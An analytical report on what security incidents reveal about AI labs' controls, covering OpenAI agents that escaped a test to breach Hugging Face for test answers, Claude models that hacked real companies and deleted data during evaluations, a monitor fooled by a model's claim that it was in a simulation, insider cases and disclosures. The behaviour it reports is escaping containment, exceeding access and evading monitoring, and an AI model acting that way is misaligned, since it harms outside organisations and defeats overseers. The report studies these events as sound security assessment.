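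OpenAI's alarms mostly worked, but its response to them failed. Somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem almost at once, yet 55 days passed between the first forbidden internet access and the discovery of the link. An assessor who recorded only the time to first detection would rate OpenAI well, and one who recorded only the time to containment would blame its monitoring. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand in early July that the agents were communicating with one another, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

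The decision on 27 June to let the test continue after an alert is stronger evidence about OpenAI's controls than the escape is. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so a lab with strong controls might also have failed to stop them. Some invented figures illustrate the difference. If such an escape had a 60% chance of success at a lab with strong controls and an 80% chance at one with weak controls, it would be only about 1.3 times as likely to succeed at the weak lab. If the strong lab would let the test continue after such an alert 20% of the time and the weak lab 70%, that decision would be 3.5 times as likely at the weak lab.

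In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report makes this less impressive, because the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI would probably have traced the breach without the public notice, but not until a week after it ended. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, caught the intruder within about two days.

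Of these incidents, this one provides the most evidence about the security of model weights. By 19 July the agents controlled a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and had tokens for the services that manage its secrets and access rights. OpenAI's account of their actions there lists no access to weights. However, the agents were trying to get test answers, so the fact that they took no weights is evidence about their aims but hardly any evidence about what would have stopped them from taking weights.

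During the clean-up, OpenAI locked down the weights of the research model and related models by 23 July, then on 29 July found a version it had missed, the kind of forgotten second copy RAND warns about. It later moved all of these models to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. So copies of a model that could break into other companies had been in ordinary research storage, and OpenAI needed at least six days to find them all.

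Even so, the agents are hard to place on RAND's scale. They started inside the network with working credentials, as an insider would, and then found previously unknown flaws at a pace that few human insiders could match. Their success does not prove that a criminal gang could have done the same from outside.

### Anthropic's search of its own test records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that reviewers went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In the worst incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

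The models were taking part in exercises built by Irregular, a testing company. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they had not escaped from anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. It told Irregular and began notifying the victims on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed the incidents.

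The low rate of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, is weak evidence that Anthropic's controls were good, because most of those runs presumably took place in properly closed environments that a model could not have escaped. A fairer measure would be the number of open environments and the share of them that somebody caught before a model got out. Anthropic did badly on that measure, since the error went unnoticed for months even though the records were available.

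The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because the public might never have learned of the incidents without it. In the terms used for the two invented labs, Anthropic had a low detection rate for this kind of lapse until July, and then a high disclosure rate. Treating the announcement only as bad news would penalise the company for looking for lapses.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in a set of overlooked runs while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of all kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

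The true share may be lower, because both searches relied on Claude to read the records and may have missed the same things. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also had to correct its first description of the incidents. In July it judged that the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the exercise, but it later withdrew that judgment as too strong. In its July account of the worst incident, Anthropic mentioned access to a database. It later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published quickly and revised afterwards, which is better than a long silence, but an assessor should treat any lab's first account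 as provisional.

None of this bears directly on the security of Anthropic's weights, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company's internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. That is accurate about the weights but a little generous about the rest, since Anthropic admits in the same post that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and that its monitoring had missed tests run by third parties.

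That post is more useful as evidence about weight storage. In early April Anthropic put security ahead of other work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The results it lists include fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. These are real improvements if they work as described, but they also imply that before April more accounts had such access and at least some clusters let traffic out unless a rule blocked it. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts have standing access, so outsiders can't compare the number with the 20 people RAND allows at SL3.

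### One testing vendor, several lapses

All four of Anthropic's test incidents happened in exercises from the same vendor, which also had other customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and attributes it to the testing supply chain.

All four incidents stem from the misconfiguration and Anthropic's failure to check for it, so an assessor should treat them as closer to one failure than to four independent ones. With the failure rates from the earlier example of failed controls, one failure would favour weak controls by 4 to 1, and four independent failures by 256 to 1. The right figure here is much closer to 4 to 1, but somewhat above it, because each new exercise gave Anthropic and the vendor another chance to notice the open connection, and nobody did between January and July.

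These incidents are also a poor way to rank labs because the labs shared a vendor. If several customers failed to check that vendor's work, the failure was common practice and barely distinguishes one customer from another. (By contrast, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked controls its competitors had.) A lab that used a different vendor or ran fewer tests would look better without being any safer. The customers' responses to the incidents can distinguish them. Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and asked testers to seal their environments by default and verify this before every test. An assessor can check whether other labs have asked for the same.

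OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face does not belong in this group because it began in OpenAI's own research environment, and the models had to break through a barrier that was missing for Anthropic's models. Anthropic looked for similar incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its breach. OpenAI's announcement therefore partly explains the burst of disclosures in late July, and an assessor shouldn't read the burst as a sudden decline in security across the industry.

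Anthropic's record shows a wider pattern that the vendor does not explain. A contractor's access exposed Mythos Preview, a testing company's exercises let models onto the internet, and suppliers' software let Cathedral in. These lapses involved different outside companies and probably different teams at Anthropic, so they are closer to independent than the four test incidents. Together they suggest that Anthropic had weaker control over its suppliers than over its own systems in 2026. How Anthropic compares with other labs is uncertain, because few of them have published as much and dependence on suppliers is a problem everywhere.

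### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). That number is far larger than any of those above.

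The definition is very broad, covering models that escaped from test environments or hijacked websites, but also models that set up message boards or prompted themselves. The count includes both failed and successful attempts, in tests and in real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most incidents had caused no known harm. The figure also combines at least two companies, so readers can't tell from it which has the bigger problem.

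Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. She also cites a set of adversarial tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape 1.5% of the time, on tasks it could not finish without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts even if the barrier held every time, and each failed attempt would be evidence that the barrier works.

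Anthropic's wider search shows that the number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. An automated first pass over the 481 million records flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. A closer reading left four incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The count is probably so high mainly because the companies searched better, though a high count could still reflect weak prevention. By September, both companies had spent two months searching old records that nobody had read closely before. That sharply raised the detection rate in the formula for self-reported lapses, so the count would have risen even if the models' behaviour and the controls had stayed the same.

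A loose definition can't fully explain the count, because the searches also turned up successful intrusions. In the days before Mills's article, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack others. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A company would be unlikely to take such an expensive step because of a loose definition, so the pause is better evidence of a real weakness than the count.

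To learn more from the total, an assessor would need it split by company and severity, along with the number of runs searched, the share of attempts that succeeded and the dates of the attempts. If successful escapes per run rose over time in records searched with equal care, prevention would be getting worse relative to the models' abilities. Without those figures, "tens of thousands" should hardly change an assessor's estimate of how well either lab protects its weights.

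### Which details reveal the most

The details of an incident rank roughly as follows, from most to least useful for judging whether somebody could steal a lab's weights.

1. **What the intruder could have reached.** This decides whether the incident bears on weights at all. OpenAI's agents controlled part of a research environment and held tokens for its access systems, so their case matters more than a break-in to a sales database.
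2. **What the lab did after the first warning.** An attacker with an unknown flaw may get past anyone's defences, but the lab alone decides whether to stop a test after an alert. Outsiders rarely learn this, and when they do it usually comes from the lab's own report.
3. **How little the attacker needed.** A cheap attack counts against a lab at more levels of RAND's scale than an expensive one. This would rank higher if outsiders could judge the cost better, but AI agents now do in hours what used to take a skilled team much longer.
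4. **Who noticed, and how soon.** Discovery by an outsider suggests weak monitoring, as with Mythos Preview. The clue is less reliable than it looks, since companies can word their accounts so that a late or partial discovery sounds like a prompt one.
5. **Whether similar lapses recur.** Repetition separates a habit from bad luck, but only after the assessor has merged lapses that share a cause.
6. **What the intruder took.** This dominates the headlines but depends largely on the intruder's aims. Cathedral held back on purpose, and OpenAI's models wanted the answers to a test.
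7. **How many incidents there were.** A count mixes the lab's controls with its size, its definitions and how hard it has searched, and the last of these can change the total a thousandfold in a single summer.

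## Insider cases, staff warnings and security hiring

On 9 October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026). He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, and the company fired him on the day of his arrest. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, so most of what follows is the prosecution's side of an untried case.

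### The recorder in the conference room

OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room on 30 September. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, probably two days earlier. OpenAI said it used its own models to analyse the device and trace it to an engineer, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had filmed him near it about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed him on 5 October going in and checking behind the television. That day security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found a second recorder.

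Nobody has said publicly why OpenAI's staff looked behind the television. If they were on a routine sweep for listening devices, a detective control worked. But if a technician was fixing the screen, the find was luck and is hardly any evidence about OpenAI's controls.

Between 17 August and 16 September, the engineer allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. According to a court filing cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

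These searches are some of the best evidence in the case. An engineer on a product team has no obvious need to know who will meet a foreign minister, yet he apparently learned this from the tool. Before such tools existed, he would have had to know which document to open or which colleague to ask, and the colleague might have wondered why he was asking. An AI assistant that can search everything an employee is allowed to read makes loose permissions much more dangerous, even if nobody changes them.

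OpenAI evidently kept records of at least some of his questions, since prosecutors can quote them. There is no sign that anybody read them before 30 September. Most were questions that any new employee might ask, so a monitoring system would have had to detect the combination. If it had, OpenAI could have had up to six weeks' warning.

The two days between installation and discovery may be the wrong measure of how quickly OpenAI detected the recording. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that by late November prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI on the engineer's personal computer. Prosecutors said the recordings were made throughout September and that many involved possible trade secrets. A device installed on 28 September can't have made the earlier recordings. If prosecutors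 are right, the recording went on for up to four weeks before anyone noticed, and OpenAI found only the last part of it.

A microphone is a tool for stealing research ideas and plans, so this lapse should be classed as one in protecting those. None of this is evidence that anyone could have copied OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, though that statement covers only what it had noticed by then.

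### Whether there was a spy

Much of the early coverage treated the case as Saudi espionage. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked the tickets after a cancellation. The defence replied that the service member was a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. Reuters also reported that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

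The judge released the former OpenAI engineer on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that he said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Prosecutors say their investigation is not over.

The lapse would reflect worse on OpenAI's controls if no foreign intelligence service was involved. An SL3 lab should stop a lone insider, so if one employee recorded executives for a month with a thumb-sized circuit board, OpenAI failed to protect its conversations from a threat that SL3 covers. If a state had planned the operation and supplied the equipment, the same result might be compatible with SL3.

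### What an arrest is worth

An arrest means that an insider got far enough to commit an alleged crime and that somebody caught him. Whether the arrest counts for or against a lab depends on how often insiders try, how many the lab catches and how many of those it reports to the police.

In an invented example, a weak lab has three serious insider attempts in ten years and catches 20% of them, while a strong lab has one and catches 60%. Each lab catches an average of 0.6 insiders per decade. If they call the police equally often after catching someone, an arrest is equally likely at either lab, so an arrest alone should not change an assessor's estimate of a lab's security. But the weak lab misses an average of 2.4 insiders per decade, while the strong lab misses 0.4.

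Having hired the culprit is also weak evidence that a lab vets its staff poorly. A background check looks for past trouble, so it can't catch someone whom a foreign intelligence service or a rival approaches after he starts work. To fault the vetting, an assessor would need to know of a warning sign that the lab missed when it hired him, and none is public in the OpenAI case.

The physical controls are more informative. An engineer who wasn't authorized to use the executive room was able to enter it, and the room had no camera. Either the door was unlocked or his badge opened it, and both are design failures because no physical control enforced the rule against his entry. His entry on 5 October is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was by then watching the room and may have left it open on purpose.

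In OpenAI's favour, its own staff found the device and the company promptly called the FBI. The case is weaker evidence of its willingness to disclose. The criminal complaint identified it only as "Company 1", but its identity was unlikely to stay secret for long once the Justice Department announced the arrest.

### How copying at Google and xAI came to light

Court cases involving two other companies let readers compare how long an insider can go unnoticed. In a March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the Justice Department announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The department accused him of moving confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026.

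According to the indictment, Ding uploaded files for almost a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted material from Google's documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The original charges covered more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer.

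Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It only then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Evidence of the first upload had been in Google's logs for more than 19 months. As with OpenAI's test agents in July 2026, the first alert did not lead to a proper search. Google took Ding's word for about three weeks, when such a search would have exposed him.

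xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop in late July, days before he resigned, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying about two and a half weeks later, when it reviewed logs from software meant to detect and block such transfers. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and xAI had a commercial interest in portraying a rival's new hire as a thief.

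| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insider took, or allegedly took | Recordings of conversations | Files on chips and software | Confidential files |
| How long the taking lasted | Up to a month | Almost a year | Apparently a single day |
| Time from first act to discovery | Up to a month | More than 19 months | About two and a half weeks |
| What exposed it | Staff found a recorder | A later upload, then news of a secret company | A review of security logs |
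| Legal position | Not-guilty plea | Conviction | Civil lawsuit |

xAI comes out best on speed and Google worst, but this is a poor ranking of the three companies. Ding disguised his copying and spread it over many months, whereas the xAI engineer allegedly took his files at the moment when employers watch most closely, just before leaving. The Google case also began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT made AI research an obvious target, and Google may have changed its controls since.

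In all three cases the information had probably left the company before anyone noticed. xAI's software was supposed to block transfers as well as record them, but if xAI's account is right, it only recorded this one. Reviewing logs after an engineer has resigned helps a company sue him but doesn't recover the secrets.

The table leaves out the longest thefts, because companies can only sue or report the insiders they find. Three cases are also too few to give a typical time to discovery, but they show that a theft can go undetected for 19 months at a company with one of the world's largest security teams. A clean record of a year or two at a much smaller lab is therefore very weak evidence that no employee is taking its research.

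### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Employees often know about weak controls long before an incident exposes them. In a November 2026 Reuters article, five unnamed people described years of internal warnings about security at OpenAI. Some staff raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

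Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Research documents were on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and in Slack. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

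OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including the weights.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI did not deny that most of its code was in one place or that many employees could read it. It said that "much" of its most sensitive work was elsewhere, so some may not have been. AsiaOne does not report when the separate repositories came into use or how many people can open them. One of the five sources agreed with OpenAI that it has restricted access to sensitive work.

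The staff accounts are therefore fair evidence that OpenAI protected its research ideas poorly for some years, because they describe wide internal access rather than compartmentalisation. They provide almost no evidence about how well it protected its model weights. If an assessor accepts OpenAI's reply, an engineer who could read the whole shared repository would still have needed some other means of access to copy a model.

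*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This is consistent with OpenAI's own record of June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. The emails suggest that deadlines played a part in such decisions, which outsiders could not have learned from OpenAI's technical account.

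### How far to trust the staff

Almost any large company has employees who think its security is inadequate, including some whose job is to find weaknesses in it. A lab with strong controls is therefore nearly as likely to have some complaints as a lab with weak ones. An assessor has to look at who is complaining, about what, and when.

Like several lapses with a single cause, five sources who all heard the same story from the same colleague are little better evidence than one. The five people in the Reuters article worked for, or dealt with, the same company and may well know one another. The two employees in the New York Times story could be among them. A cautious assessor might count the sources in both articles as two or three independent accounts.

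Specific claims deserve more trust than general ones, mainly because a company can contradict them. OpenAI qualified one such claim, "Most of the code is in one repository", but did not deny it. An assessor can learn more from an anonymous description of one badly set permission than from a signed opinion about motives across the industry. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, gave an opinion of that sort when he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", though he took a risk that the unnamed sources did not by using his own name.

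Several former employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. This is weak evidence because people tend to find events unsurprising once they have happened. A dated email is much better evidence, since its author could not have known what would follow. But reporters look for warnings after an incident, so they tend to report the ones that came true and miss the ones that didn't. The value of the two emails therefore depends partly on how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received that year and how many of those were wrong.

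It is hard to judge a claim by its source's motive. A former employee may resent the company or work for a competitor, but many also hold shares in their former employer and lose money if the public stops trusting it. Motive matters most when nobody can check the claim. If the company confirms the substance, as OpenAI partly did, an assessor can ignore the source's reasons for talking.

The most common fault in such accounts is probably that they are out of date. Former employees' knowledge ends when they leave, and some of these complaints date from 2022, when OpenAI was much smaller. DePue left before OpenAI's July breach and its later reorganisation. An assessor should record the last date on which each source could have seen the control in question, which news reports often omit.

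The five people said that information was too widely available inside OpenAI. The court filing in the recorder case is newer evidence from a different source. It describes an engineer on a product team who, apparently in the summer of 2026, could find out about executives' travel and meetings with foreign ministers. That supports the staff's account of a general habit, though OpenAI may protect research differently from travel plans.

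Staff warnings can also decline for reasons unrelated to security. Bot Mutiny notes that in early October 2026 OpenAI defended dismissing three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and that the three denied wrongdoing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a sensible rule or punishing critics. In either case, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to keep quiet, so fewer complaints from OpenAI staff in 2027 would not be good evidence of better controls.

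### Recruits from the CIA and the FBI

Labs have responded to the threat from insiders by hiring people with counterintelligence experience. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of these efforts. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and it warns investors about job applicants with false identities.

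A new security position can mean that a lab is investing before anything goes wrong, or that it has just discovered a gap. Often it means both, since a company rarely pays for a new team until someone has shown that it needs one. An assessor who sees a sudden burst of hiring should therefore lower their estimate of how strong the lab's controls were last year and raise their estimate for next year.

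OpenAI hired Mahairas more than a year before its staff found the recorder, so it was not reacting to that case. But hiring a senior person is weak evidence of good security controls. A year after he arrived, an executive conference room had no camera, and an unauthorized engineer could allegedly get into it. An assessor who raised OpenAI's rating in August 2025 because of his CV would have done so too early.

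Advisers and directors are even weaker evidence. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. They can ask good questions, but they don't review access logs. They also help a company win government contracts, so a lab with weak controls has as much reason to appoint them as a lab with strong ones.

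### A quarter of the production engineers

Reuters reported, citing a single source, that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. If true, this is better evidence than any individual appointment, because it took those engineers off other work while the company was preparing to sell shares and competing to release models.

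The date suggests that OpenAI was responding to July's Hugging Face breach, and the size suggests that it found a good deal to repair. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers in April, before its own incidents became public. The two figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's is a share of an unknown total and Anthropic's is a count, and "production engineers" may be a narrow group. The earlier start counts modestly in Anthropic's favour, though its models had already broken into at least one outside system by then without anybody noticing.

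Borrowed engineers also cannot replace the security team on RAND's SL3 list. They can rebuild a permissions system in a few months, which may be just what OpenAI needs, but unless some of them stay, they will not be there to investigate an odd alert a year later. An assessor should therefore look for permanent security posts in the months after a reassignment.

On 2 November OpenAI also announced that outside researchers would join a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). They come from Cathedral, the startup that had just broken into Anthropic's business systems. Inviting people who have just broken into a rival is a real test, which a company that expected to fail might avoid. However, the announcement came one day before the Reuters article. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they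 publish, so OpenAI probably knew the story was coming and had a reason to announce something. The invitation will be stronger evidence if OpenAI publishes what Cathedral finds.

### Turnstiles and closed buildings

OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times calls "tented spaces", and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, staff from other departments cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

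Visitors and employees can see physical barriers, so a journalist can confirm that a turnstile exists far more easily than that a server rejects unauthorised requests. Physical barriers protect conversations, whiteboards and unattended laptops, but they do much less to protect model weights, which an attacker would normally try to copy over a network.

Constantin doesn't say whether OpenAI separated its meeting rooms before or after September 2026. If it did so afterwards, it has fixed the fault that the recorder exposed, and the case should count for less in an assessment of its offices today. If the separate areas already existed, an employee allegedly got past them, and the barrier is weaker than it looks.

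### Do companies hire after a breach?

Sarah Bana, Erik Brynjolfsson and three co-authors studied how companies' hiring changes after a data breach. They matched breach records to the companies' online job adverts and used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in hiring at a breached company with the change over the same period at companies without a breach. This helps avoid mistaking a general rise in demand for security staff for an effect of the breach.

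After a breach, a company was about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. Breached companies also advertised for public relations staff, often before they looked for security staff. The average company was willing to pay about $62,000 a year in additional wages for security, public relations and legal workers combined, which is less than one experienced security engineer costs.

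Breaches have a real but small effect on security hiring, so a job advert is weak evidence of a hidden breach. Suppose that 20% of companies (an invented figure) advertise a security job in a given month without a breach, and 22% do so after one. An advert would then be only 1.1 times as likely after a breach as without one. Large AI labs advertise security jobs nearly all the time, so for them the ratio is even closer to 1.

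The study covers ordinary companies and breaches that became public, and it measures job adverts rather than controls, so an assessor can't use it to judge whether the new staff prevented anything. It does suggest that large reactions are unusual. If the average breached company adds less than one salary, a lab that reassigns a quarter of a department considers its problem much more serious than an average breach, or has far more to lose.

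### What a job advert gives away

Readers can still learn more from the text of a job advert than from the fact that it was posted. Bana and her co-authors did not test which details predict good or bad security, so the following is judgement.

The most revealing detail in a job advert is probably whether the role is new. An advert for a lab's first insider-risk investigator implies that nobody has been doing the job full time. Phrases such as "build the programme from the ground up" suggest a new role, although recruiters also use them to make an existing post sound exciting. Older adverts and current staff's profiles on professional networking sites can usually show whether the role already existed.

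A security job advert is more informative when it describes the scope of the role specifically. An advert that lists "review who has standing access to model weights" as a duty identifies both a control and what it protects, and suggests that the lab either does this already or has decided that it must. An advert that offers a chance to "secure the future of AI" contains no information about controls.

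The reporting line affects who wins an argument about a deadline. A head of security who reports to the chief executive can ask for a release to wait, but one who reports to the head of product has to ask the person whose release it is. OpenAI currently has a version of this problem, because Sottiaux oversees product development and now also leads the work to secure internal systems. He can move engineers, which a security chief might not be able to do, but he would also have to delay his own products. The two employees who wrote to executives about the tests lost this kind of argument about a deadline.

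The seniority of an advertised role is more ambiguous. A search for a director often means that a programme is about to start or has lost its leader, while a run of adverts for analysts suggests that a programme exists and needs people to read its alerts. Analysts may matter more for the risk of insider theft, because at Google the logs contained the evidence but nobody checked them.

An assessor should save dated copies of job adverts, since companies delete them once they fill or cancel the job. If the same insider-risk job is still open after nine months, the work is probably not getting done, even if the lab has announced investment in security.

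## What labs disclose and what they must report

Labs also describe their own security in public. The credibility of such a statement depends largely on what the lab would lose if it were false. Anthropic, for example, published three kinds of statements between July and October 2026.

| Kind of statement | Who can punish a false one | How that shapes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post | Customers and readers, and shareholders if the company is listed | The lab chooses the subject, the timing and the detail |
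| Risk report under a safety framework | The same people, and California's attorney general | The lab covers set topics but can redact |
| Securities filing | Anyone who bought the shares, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Facts are worded carefully, and warnings run very long |

A lab can revise a voluntary post that it gets wrong, as Anthropic did with its July account of its test incidents. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, shareholders have been able to sue over a misleading post that moved the price. Anthropic's later posts therefore deserve slightly more trust, though they may also disclose less.

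Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has sections on redactions and external review, but the company can rewrite this policy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, adds some outside pressure by forbidding large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of sales, and reputation is still the main deterrent.

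Securities filings are the most expensive disclosures to get wrong. A company that sells shares to the public is liable to the buyers for a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement, even an honest one. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice saying so. Because extra warnings cost almost nothing and reduce the risk of liability, a company's lawyers list as many risks as they can. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

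### Telling an admission from standard wording

Most of those pages describe things that could happen to any company. A specific admission includes at least one past event, named gap, date, number, or change from the last version. If a rival could publish the same sentence unchanged, it probably isn't specific.

| What Anthropic wrote, in substance | What makes it specific |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose existential risks (prospectus) | Nothing |
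| Misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems (prospectus) | A named route, but no event |
| Applicants with false identities have targeted it (prospectus) | A past event, without a date or number |
| Its security does not cover sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers (risk report) | A named gap |
| Monitoring misses some staff who use sensitive computing clusters (risk report) | A named gap, with an event behind it |
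| Biological-weapons filters were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 (risk report) | An event, a gap, dates, numbers and a changed rating |

In its sentence about applicants, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic writes that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted". A company that had seen no such applicants would write "may be". The difference matters legally. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data.

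So the event almost certainly happened, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's controls. North Korean workers and others apply under false names to technology companies everywhere, and nearly any lab that checks its applicants will have caught some. The sentence shows that Anthropic caught at least one. An assessor would want to know whether anyone got the job, and the word "targeted" leaves that open.

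Investors also search a prospectus for the words "material weakness", meaning a control flaw that could let a significant accounting error through. Finding the term is informative, but its absence means little because a newly listed company does not have to formally assess its financial controls until its second annual report. For Anthropic, that probably means early 2028. Even then, the assessment will cover accounting, and a company with accurate accounts can still have poorly secured servers.

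### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering events up to 15 July. Its best-known passage is in an appendix on the security of model weights. A security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those two groups.

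The concession drew new attention on 5 December, when the Financial Times wrote about weak defences at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises that story. But the concession hardly helps to rank labs, because a lab with good controls and a lab with poor ones could both make it truthfully. A lab that claimed to stop the best state hackers would deserve more suspicion. The concession does put an upper limit on Anthropic's security. By its own account, Anthropic is below RAND's SL4, and it is also below SL3 if the insiders it excludes are the kind RAND had in mind, employees with real access and few resources.

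The gap may not have been new either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's claim that Anthropic had earlier dropped a commitment to strong insider protection at this security level without saying so plainly. If that is right, part of the gap opened when Anthropic redefined its target, and only readers who compared versions of the policy would have noticed.

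The same appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Several resemble RAND's SL3 measures. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so any given control is more likely than not to have a limit that readers don't know about.

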